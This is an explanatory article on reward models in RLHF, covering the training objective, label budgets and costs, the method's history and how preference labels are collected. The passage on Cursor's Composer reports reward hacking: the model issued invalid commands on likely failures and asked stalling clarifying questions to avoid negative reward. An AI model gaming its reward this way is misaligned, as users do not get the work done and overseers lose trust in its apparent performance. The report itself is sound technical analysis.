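# Reward models in place of human ratings in RLHF: what they save, what labels they need and how training goes wrong

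## What RLHF does and where human ratings enter it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine learning model, usually a language model, towards behaviour that people prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces some behaviour and receives a reward, which is a number for how good the behaviour was. A training algorithm then adjusts the model so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the score. RLHF is for tasks that have no score, where success depends on what people think of the result.

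Reinforcement learning needs judgments faster than people can give them, so the usual method replaces the person with a second model, called a *reward model*. People compare a limited number of outputs, the reward model learns to predict which output they would choose, and its predictions then serve as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in February 2026, still describes RLHF as an important tool for deploying the latest systems.

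### A summariser as the example

When an assistant summarises a text, the text is the *prompt* and the summary is the *response*. The assistant writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each point it has a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The assistant is therefore a *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The *reward* is a number for how good the response was. An *episode* is one attempt that ends in a reward, here one prompt and one response.

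Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a language model to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit. Each episode ended when the model produced its end-of-text token, and the model received a reward only then, for the whole summary.

Nobody has a formula for that reward. The nearest thing in summarisation research is ROUGE, a family of measures based on how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. A summary can reuse most of the reference's words and still get wrong who left whom, while a faithful summary in different words can score poorly. Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE scores with people's choices between two summaries. When the summaries came from models with supervised training only, people's choices matched the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For summaries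 from their improved model, the figure fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance. They wanted summaries that faithfully convey the post to someone who reads only the summary. A person who has read both texts can judge this without being able to write the standard down as a calculation.

### The order of work

The process starts with *supervised fine-tuning*. Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that could already continue text and trained it on about 123,000 Reddit posts to reproduce the summaries the posters had written. This gives a starting model that writes passable summaries, but imitation has limits. The training loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, and it pushes the model to copy poor human summaries as well as good ones.

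Next, the researchers drew summaries of each post from several sources, including the starting model, the current policy and the human-written references, and sent them in pairs to labellers, who picked the better summary in each pair. Each recorded choice is a *preference label*, and the project's public dataset holds 64,832 of them. Comparisons have an advantage over marks out of ten because people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

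The labels are used to train the reward model, which begins as a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new output layer that produces a single number. Supervised learning adjusts it until the summary the labeller chose tends to get the higher number (the loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons). It can then score any summary of any post, including summaries no one has read. Lambert says it fills the role of the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, which is to return rewards, except that the reward model is trained on people's preferences.

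Policy training comes last and runs in a loop without human involvement. The policy, which also begins as a copy of the fine-tuned model, receives a post and writes a summary. The reward model scores the summary, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, here proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the policy's probabilities towards summaries that score well.

Stiennon and colleagues had people compare model-written summaries with human-written references. People preferred the summaries from an RLHF policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only supervised fine-tuning. Some of the gain came from the RLHF policies writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowers their preference rates by roughly five percentage points.

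### The objective

The policy does not train on the reward model's score alone. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a charge from it, and most later work has kept the same form. The quantity that training tries to make as large as possible is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$$

The symbols are as follows.

- $x$ is a prompt, drawn from a collection of prompts $D$.
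- $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$ means that the response comes from the policy itself.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for that response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many prompts and responses. The first term is therefore the *expected reward*.
- $\rho$ is the starting model, which stays fixed.
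- $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$ over the same prompts and the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as the policy favours responses that were unlikely at the start.
- $\beta$ is the price per unit of divergence, which the person running the training sets.

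In practice the charge applies response by response, so that the reward for one summary is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the reward model gives a summary 1.5, $\beta$ is 0.05, and the policy is now 1,000 times as likely to produce that summary as the starting model was. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the penalty is 0.05 × 6.9, or about 0.35, and the policy trains on a reward of about 1.15. If the probability had not changed, the penalty would be zero. A response that has become less likely has a negative penalty, which raises its reward slightly, but the average penalty over the policy's own responses is never negative.

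According to Stiennon and colleagues, this *KL penalty* discourages the policy from collapsing onto one way of responding. It also keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are more likely to be accurate. In tasks where the policy continued a passage in a particular style, Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only the style. So $\beta$ also determines how much of the final behaviour comes from the labels and how much from the starting model. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) studies this trade-off on the same Reddit task, comparing a new training algorithm with PPO across a range of values of $\beta$.

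### Rating every response by hand

A more direct design would have no reward model. The policy would write a summary, a person would read the post and the summary and give a numerical score, and the algorithm would update the policy using that score. This design would avoid prediction errors in the reward, because the reward would be the human judgment itself.

Having people rate every episode is impractical because training a policy takes so many. Ziegler and colleagues ran 2 million episodes to train a policy, but used only 60,000 human comparisons for summarisation and as few as 5,000 for the style tasks. Their summarisation runs handled 512 episodes at a time, so if people had rated every episode, training would have stopped about 3,900 times to wait for 512 new ratings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had already called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that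 need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

The direct design also uses each rating only once, in the update on the summary that was rated. A preference label used to train a reward model affects the score of every later response. If the first run goes badly, the same labels can serve a second run with a different $\beta$, whereas the direct design would need another 2 million ratings. The drawback of using a reward model is that the policy trains on predictions of human judgment, so it is pushed towards responses that get high predictions, whether or not a person would agree with them.

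### Two meanings of "online"

The literature uses "online" in two senses, and confusing them makes it hard to see what the reward model contributes. In *online RL*, the policy trains on responses it generates during training, so each batch comes from roughly the current policy. Either people or a reward model can score these responses. In *online label collection*, labellers judge responses from the changing policy during training, and the researchers refit the reward model as the labels come in. In *offline label collection*, the labellers finish before policy training starts and see only responses from the starting model.

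A team can therefore finish labelling before it starts online RL. The subtitle of *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* uses "online RLHF" in this sense, with a reward model scoring new summaries from the policy. Stiennon and colleagues call the earlier work of Ziegler and colleagues online because, in the summarisation runs, labelling continued while the policy trained. They call their own labelling offline, though it falls somewhere between the two definitions above, because they sent labellers large batches between rounds of training and included summaries from newer policies as well as from the starting model.

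Rating every response by hand is online in both senses, because the responses are new and people must judge them as they appear. With a reward model, the policy can keep learning from its own new responses after labelling has ended.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were putting a learned model of human feedback between the person and the learner before large language models existed. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, described TAMER, a framework they first published in 2008, in which a person watches a program act and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. Earlier systems, such as the Cobot program in the text-based online world LambdaMOO, had used people's signals directly as the reward in a reinforcement learning algorithm. TAMER instead fitted a model to the signals and chose actions by the model's predictions.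 With nine human trainers, it averaged about 66 cleared lines per game of Tetris by the third game. Around 2011 and 2012, several groups began using comparisons instead of approval, an approach that became known as preference-based reinforcement learning. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had a robot demonstrate a behaviour and an expert rank it against others. The robot then used an estimate learned from the rankings to build its next attempt. Their follow-up, *APRIL* (2012), was aimed at cases such as robot swarms, where an expert can neither write a reward nor demonstrate the behaviour but can still rank what the robots do. A couple of dozen rankings were enough on two small test problems. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, showed an expert pairs of short runs and tried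 to ask as few questions as possible. Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that numerical rewards are often unavailable or arbitrary. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used deep neural networks for Atari games and simulated robots, and Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues used them in *Deep TAMER*. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to large pretrained language models in 2019.

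TAMER comes closest to turning reinforcement learning into supervised learning. Reinforcement learning is hard partly because a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer removes this difficulty, because the trainer already has a move's consequences in mind when pressing a key to rate it. The signal is therefore a direct label on that move, and modelling the trainer "is a supervised learning problem". Their program used this model to score every available move and took the best one, without adding up future rewards.

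That last step works in Tetris because a falling piece has only a limited number of places to land. It does not work for the summariser, because the 50,257-token vocabulary that Ziegler and colleagues used allows more than $10^{225}$ strings of 48 tokens, far too many for a reward model to score. Standard RLHF instead uses online RL to train a policy to produce responses that score well. It therefore still needs reinforcement learning, even though the reward comes from a model trained by supervised learning.

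The practical task is then to train a policy to match human judgment using a fixed number of labels. Someone building the summariser has a starting model, plenty of posts and money for, say, 20,000 comparisons. Most will go to training the reward model. Some must be held out to test whether it predicts choices it has not seen, and others must be saved for the end, when people compare the finished policy's summaries with the starting model's.

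## Estimating how many ratings are needed and what they cost

Whether 20,000 comparisons are enough depends on how much a policy can learn from each rating, and in reinforcement learning it learns very little. Translation researchers call such a rating *bandit feedback*. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) defines this as feedback where the system produces one output and receives a score for it, but never sees a correct output or the scores other outputs would have earned.

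### Why one rating teaches so little

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, is the simplest algorithm for learning from such scores, and PPO builds on the same idea. It estimates the *policy gradient*, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters so that the expected reward rises fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

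Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $J(\theta)$ for its expected reward. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in the parameters that would make response $y$ more likely. The number $b$ is a *baseline*, usually an average of recent rewards. Training makes responses that score above $b$ more likely and those that score below it less likely.

The expectation covers every possible summary of every post, so the algorithm has to estimate it from a sample. The estimate is noisy partly because the reward doesn't indicate which words raised or lowered it. The log-probability of a summary is a sum over its tokens, and the same factor $r - b$ multiplies every term. If a 48-token summary is good except for one invented name, a low rating makes all 48 tokens less likely. The algorithm can isolate the effect of the name only by averaging over many summaries,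 some with it and some without.

A toy example shows roughly how noisy the gradient estimates are. Suppose a post has two possible summaries, A and B, and the policy writes each half the time. A labeller approves A with probability 55% and B with probability 50%, and an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of writing A, the true gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.50) = 0.0125. With the baseline at the average reward, 0.525, a single episode gives an estimate close to either +0.25 or −0.25, and its sign is right 52.5% of the time. The standard deviation of one estimate is about twenty times the gradient, so it takes about 400 episodes to bring the standard error of the average down to the size of the gradient.

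Setting the baseline to zero would leave the estimate correct on average but roughly double its variance in this example, so the same precision would take about twice as many ratings. To reduce the variance, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, subtracted a running average of rewards. RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, uses the average of the current batch. In algorithms that compare several attempts at the same prompt, the baseline is the average reward of those attempts. The newsletter SemiAnalysis points out that a group in which every attempt gets the same reward gives no training signal, so if a post is so easy that a labeller approves every summary of it, those ratings contribute nothing to training.

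The standard formula for comparing two proportions leads to similar numbers. Suppose people approve of one version of the policy's summaries 50% of the time and of another version's 55% of the time. To detect the difference with 80% probability, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of ratings needed for each version is

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

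The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% probability, and 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no rating near 50%. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so a gap of 2.5 points would take about 6,270 ratings of each version.

Each improvement doesn't need to be proven to this standard during policy training. Training takes thousands of small steps on weak evidence, and many of the errors cancel. But it needs new ratings throughout, because the policy gradient is an average over the current policy's responses. Old ratings become less useful as updates change the policy. PPO allows some reuse of each batch, and Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over every batch before moving on to new summaries.

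They also measured how far a reward model can reduce the number of judgments when the labeller is perfectly consistent. The labeller was a classifier that scored how positive each passage sounded and always chose the highest-scoring one. A policy trained with a reward model built from 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices did nearly as well as one trained on the classifier's own score in every episode. People are less consistent than a classifier, so this result is close to a best case.

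### Comparisons for robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues ran the first large test with people in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. These tasks already had a reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure the result. In the games, they also painted over the on-screen score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and picked the clip in which better things happened. They took 3 to 5 seconds per pair on average. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices while the agent was learning.

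On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated labeller, they did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before success. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, a task with no existing reward, using 900 comparisons that they labelled themselves in under an hour.

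The Atari agents trained for 50 million timesteps with 5,500 human comparisons. Human labels usually worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels, or slightly worse. On Q*bert the agent never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. On the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than one trained on the true score with the same type of algorithm, because the labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. Training was also less stable with learned rewards than with true rewards, most clearly on the robot tasks, with more variation around a similar average. A budget should therefore allow for more than one run.

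The 5,500 pairs of 25-timestep clips in the Atari experiments covered 275,000 timesteps, or about half of one per cent of the training. Watching all 50 million timesteps at 15 a second would take a person about 926 hours, whereas Christiano and colleagues put the labour for 5,000 labels at about 5 hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Computing cost about $25 for a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor. The researchers argued that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit, since labour and computing already cost similar amounts.

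They also tested collecting every label at the start, which is the cheapest way to organise the work, but it did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points without trying to score, so the same rally repeated forever. The reward model had been trained only on early play and captured just part of the true reward. In the normal Atari schedule, the researchers collected 500 comparisons of an untrained agent's play and spread the rest over the training run at a decreasing rate.

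On the robot tasks, the reward model learned much less from a comparison of two single frames than from a comparison of two clips. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Labellers needed some time to understand what was happening, and after that their time grew roughly linearly with the length of the clip. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which that was true. With summaries, this initial step takes much longer, because the labeller has to read the post before judging anything. Ziegler and colleagues spread the reading time by showing four summaries of each post at once.

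### A budget for the summariser

Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million episodes and 60,000 labels. If a judgment takes 30 seconds and labellers earn $15 an hour, rating every episode would take about 16,700 hours and cost $250,000. The 60,000 labels would take 500 hours and cost $7,500.

| Assumptions | Rating every episode | 60,000 labels and a reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds, $15 an hour | 16,700 hours, $250,000 | 500 hours, $7,500 |
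| 2 minutes, $15 an hour | 66,700 hours, $1 million | 2,000 hours, $30,000 |
| 2 minutes, $45 an hour | 66,700 hours, $3 million | 2,000 hours, $90,000 |
| 30 seconds for a rating but 60 for a comparison, $15 an hour | 16,700 hours, $250,000 | 1,000 hours, $15,000 |
| Five training runs, 30 seconds, $15 an hour | 83,300 hours, $1.25 million | 500 hours, $7,500 |

Changing the wage or the reading time multiplies both columns equally, so direct rating stays about 33 times as expensive. If a comparison takes twice as long as a rating, the ratio falls to 17. Further training runs raise the ratio, because only direct rating needs new ratings for each run. The last row assumes that the same labels remain good enough for all five runs, which the Pong result gives some reason to doubt. The table also omits the computing and engineering that the reward model requires.

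A team that had to pay for each rating wouldn't plan for 2 million episodes, so $250,000 overstates what it would spend. With the same $7,500, it could rate 60,000 episodes, enough for 117 policy updates in batches of 512. A full run on the reward model's predictions has about 3,900 updates.

Twenty people working 40-hour weeks could finish 500 hours of labelling in less than a week. They would need about 21 weeks for 16,700 hours, even without pauses between batches.

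For the person with 20,000 comparisons to spend, the same arithmetic gives 167 hours and $2,500 at the lowest assumed time and pay, or 667 hours and $30,000 at two minutes and $45 an hour. Some of that goes on checking the labels. Ziegler and colleagues had five different labellers answer each of 5% of their queries, which adds a fifth to the cost. Some also goes on testing the final policy. Showing that people prefer its summaries 55% of the time, when 50% would mean no difference, takes about 780 comparisons at the same 80% power and 5% significance level.

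### What labels cost in 2025 and 2026

Hourly pay and contract totals are easier to find than the price of a single comparison. In his textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert describes collecting this data as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000 but doesn't say how many comparisons that buys.

Pay has risen far above the minimum wage of 2017. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI models for a living, describes an unemployed content marketer who found copywriting work advertised from $45 an hour at Mercor. The company recruits professionals to produce training data, and about 30,000 of them are active each week. On her first project, she wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each and detailed criteria for judging answers, which is different work from comparing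 answers. Each task took several hours.

The buyer pays more than the rater earns, because the vendor keeps a share. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. If that share applied to work at $45 an hour, the buyer would pay about $67.50 an hour. A 30-second comparison would cost about 56 cents and a five-minute one about $5.60, so 20,000 comparisons would cost between $11,000 and $113,000. Lambert's $500,000 contract would buy roughly 89,000 five-minute comparisons. These estimates are rough because they apply one company's average to one advertised wage, but they suggest that reading time affects the bill more than anything else the buyer can control.

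Records of people at work cost far more per item. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) gives price quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour, and about 10,000 yuan for a work task with every step recorded. It also describes model developers who now calculate the return on the data they buy and blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess.

The vendors' revenue gives some idea of what the large laboratories spend, although it covers expert answers, scoring criteria and evaluations as well as preference labels. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, put annualised gross revenue in 2026 at $2 billion for Mercor, more than $1 billion for its competitor Handshake and $500 million for Micro1. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a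 year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate reported in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

These sums are small beside the cost of computing. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* mentions a forecast of $500 million in one year for acquiring training data of every kind. The Decoder puts OpenAI's planned spending on model training in 2026 at $32 billion. If both figures refer to the same year, data costs less than 2% as much as training. Labour and computing cost nearly the same in the Atari experiments, but that is no longer true for a company of OpenAI's size. For a small team that trains a modest summariser on rented machines, labels may well be the largest expense.

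Delay can matter as much as money. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The buyer and vendor use the first weeks to calibrate the instructions, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early data. The labels are meant to visibly improve the model by week four or five. Buyers have to book labellers for mathematics and programming weeks ahead and can't easily postpone the work, so if the model isn't ready, they keep receiving comparisons of responses from a model they have little confidence in. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on data that was never used in a final model. New customers with small budgets may also have to wait, because vendors prioritize large customers.

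This pressure also affects the labellers. The content marketer's first project stopped two days after she joined, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. A communications expert interviewed for bianet's *Humans in the machine* described a client that sharply cut the time allowed for each task, after which workers received no pay for tasks that ran over. If a buyer limits each task to 30 seconds because that's what the budget assumed, some labels may come from people who haven't finished reading the post.

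### When users supply the ratings

All these estimates apply only when people are paid to judge. Some products collect judgments through ordinary use, which weakens the case for a reward model. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) reports more than 400 million requests to the model per day, or about 2 million every seven minutes.

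Cursor's engineers trained Tab on these reactions with a policy gradient and no reward model. In the simplified version they published, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, so the policy does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The engineers had considered a separate model to predict acceptance and hide unpromising suggestions, but they preferred to train the policy not to produce them. They had to send each new version to users to get fresh ratings, so each training step took one and a half to two hours.

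The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the gain then comes from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which this reward encourages.

The method requires a definition of rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source reconstruction that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. This rule also counts suggestions the user never read, for example because they stopped to answer the phone.

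Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) described a cycle of about five hours in which they collect billions of tokens of user interactions, then update, test and release the model. They called the objective "noisy" and said that it needs large batches. In a test against the previous version, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

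Direct training on users' reactions can still reward the wrong behaviour. Composer learned to exploit the rules that turned those reactions into rewards. The engineers had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The engineers fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

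Free ratings may also measure the wrong thing. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) examined 148,000 star ratings that eBay customers had given to about 69,000 translated product titles. Half of the titles had five stars. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, their average scores had no correlation with the customers' (−0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The customers may have been reacting to the picture, the product or the purchase. Training on the stars brought no significant improvement, and a reward model couldn't fix the problem because its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the ratings. The same kind of model reached a correlation of about 0.87 when it was trained on an automatic translation score instead.

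The customers' searches were more useful. If someone searched in Spanish and then clicked on a translated title, the researchers scored the translation by how many of its words also appeared in the search. This signal improved the translations and cost eBay nothing.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler collected ratings under better conditions and compared training directly on them with training on a reward model fitted to them. Sixteen university students rated 800 translations from German into English on a five-point scale. The researchers adjusted for each student's habit of scoring high or low and averaged the results. Their starting model scored 27.0 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Training directly on the ratings raised this to 27.5, and training on the reward model raised it to 28.1. Training on unlimited automatic scores, calculated from reference translations,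 raised it to 32.5.

The gap between 27.5 and 28.1 is modest evidence for the reward model. The direct method could only reinforce the 800 translations in the log, while the reward model could score new ones. The reward model was also trained on 90,000 automatically scored translations from other texts, which kept it from overfitting. With automatic scores in place of the human ratings for the same 800 translations, the reward model led to 28.2, almost the same result. So inconsistency in the human ratings made very little difference in this experiment, and most of the gap to 32.5 came from having so few ratings.

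The same researchers had 14 students compare the translations in pairs, and their results complicate the usual advice to collect comparisons. Raters agreed about equally in the two formats (0.23 for five-point ratings and 0.24 for comparisons, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Adjusting for each rater's habits raised agreement on the ratings to 0.28. A reward model fitted to the comparisons led to a BLEU score of 27.8, slightly below the 28.1 from ratings, but it learned from 400 pairs, while the ratings model learned from 800 scored translations. With a very small budget, ratings on a scale are worth trying if each person rates enough items for the adjustment to work.

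## Collecting preference labels and measuring their quality

A team collecting preference labels has to decide who will compare the responses, what to ask them and how to check their answers. Checking is the hard part, because there is no answer key for which of two summaries is better. Most projects rely on the agreement rate, which is how often two labellers choose the same response in the same comparison. This rate is useful, but labellers can also agree because they take the same shortcut.

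### Choosing the labellers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the labelling behind InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow written instructions. The researchers hired about 40 contractors after a screening test in which candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses. They looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own answers on both tasks. They kept the team small so that they could talk often with people who did the work full-time. But the labels record the preferences of a narrow group, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia.

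Screening didn't make the labellers more consistent with each other. Those who passed the test agreed 72.6% of the time, while a second group that never took it agreed 77.3% of the time. Reward models were only slightly less accurate on new labellers than on the ones they were trained on. Models trained on four groups of labellers correctly predicted a fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the original four.

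A careful general reader can compare summaries of Reddit posts, but some tasks need experts. Someone who can't program, for example, would probably judge two programs by how tidy they look. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on it. Labellers needed a relevant degree for science questions and experience as a software engineer for code.

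### Wording the question

An absolute score can carry more information than a comparison. For example, scores of 2 and 3 out of 10 show that both summaries are bad, not just which one is better. Ziegler and colleagues started with ratings from 1 to 10 but gave them up for practical reasons. Two good labellers could put summaries in the same order while using different parts of the scale. When most scores cluster on 7 and 8, a careless worker can keep giving 7s and pass the quality checks. The scores also drifted during training, because labellers adjusted to the new kind of summary.

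Annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) used the same scale differently when judging aesthetic quality. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and some gave the extreme scores of 1 or 5 to 10% of items while others did so for 81%. Individual annotators' rankings correlated more closely with the group's consensus when they were built from comparisons (0.78 to 0.92) than from scores (0.71 to 0.87). However, the translation students in the previous section agreed about equally in both formats.

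To save reading time, Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four summaries at once and asked them to pick the best. Each choice shows that the winner beat the other three, but not how those three rank. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine responses. A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so they got 6 to 36 pairs from each prompt. These pairs aren't independent. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must also beat C, and a labeller who misreads the prompt may get every pair wrong. When the researchers shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept each prompt's pairs together.

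The next choice is whether to allow ties. Lambert describes both a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Wang and colleagues used a six-point scale, from "much better" to "slightly better" on each side, with no tie but an option to reject both responses. Forcing a choice stops people from avoiding hard comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual annotators' tie rates ranged from zero to about 26%, and those who used ties more agreed less with the group. But if two responses are equally good, a forced choice records an arbitrary pick as a preference.

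A scale with several steps also records how strong a preference is, which helps to predict whether it will last. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time when their first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight. Those percentages correspond to only 46 strong and 29 slight preferences, so the gap could be chance. The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences. Stiennon and colleagues, with far more data, found that low-confidence labels helped the reward model less than high-confidence ones but were still worth including. They used only high-confidence labels to choose between finished reward models. It therefore makes sense to keep weak preferences for training and drop them from tests.

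Annotators differ in what they mean by "much better". In HelpSteer3-Preference, averaged labels from one vendor's annotators mostly fell on the middle step, "better", while those from another vendor's annotators clustered around no difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors had trained their annotators differently, or that the second vendor's prompts were easier. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on the strength of preferences, groups comparisons by annotator and so needs many comparisons from each one. A team that may want to use this method later should store the annotator's identity with every label.

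Written instructions matter most when each response has a different fault, as when one summary leaves out the main point and the other gets a detail wrong. Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but to usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The exception in the evaluations was a response that was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine.

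Wang and colleagues also required a justification of 10 to 50 words with each choice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset, used a language model to classify such justifications. The model identified factors close to the project's criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, in 90.1% of them and style in only 5.9%. The researchers took this as a sign that the labellers had followed the guidance. It is weak evidence of why people chose as they did, because someone drawn to the longer response can sincerely write that it is more complete.

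### Calibration, repeated labels and the prompt's author

Before buying labels in bulk, a team can test its instructions on a small batch. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which compared 64,390 pairs of generated videos, had annotators independently rate a pilot batch of 200 pairs, discuss their disagreements, and repeat the exercise until agreement stopped changing. During the main labeling, the researchers mixed in 5% planted test pairs, discarded all data from anyone who failed them, and measured agreement on 1,000 randomly chosen pairs. Planted pairs catch inattentive annotators but not those who carefully apply the wrong standard, especially if whoever wrote the test answers used the same standard.

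To measure agreement, at least some comparisons need more than one label. Stiennon and colleagues gave most comparisons to a single labeller, but drew 10–20% of each person's questions from a shared pool. Ouyang and colleagues also collected mostly single labels, to save money. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels for every pair.

The person who wrote the prompt can also judge the responses, as users do in PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets described in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026). These users know what they meant to ask, whereas Ouyang and colleagues' labellers had to guess what OpenAI's customers wanted, and the researchers acknowledged that these guesses could be wrong. But a response that flatters users or repeats their opinions will probably please them more than it would a stranger. Lambert lists whether users should judge responses to their own prompts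 as an open question, and notes that a separate judge is hardly practical in long conversations, where the user has to continue from the chosen response straight away. For the summariser, a separate judge seems better, because the person who wrote the post already knows the story and may not notice if the summary makes no sense without it.

### Labels that rewarded copying

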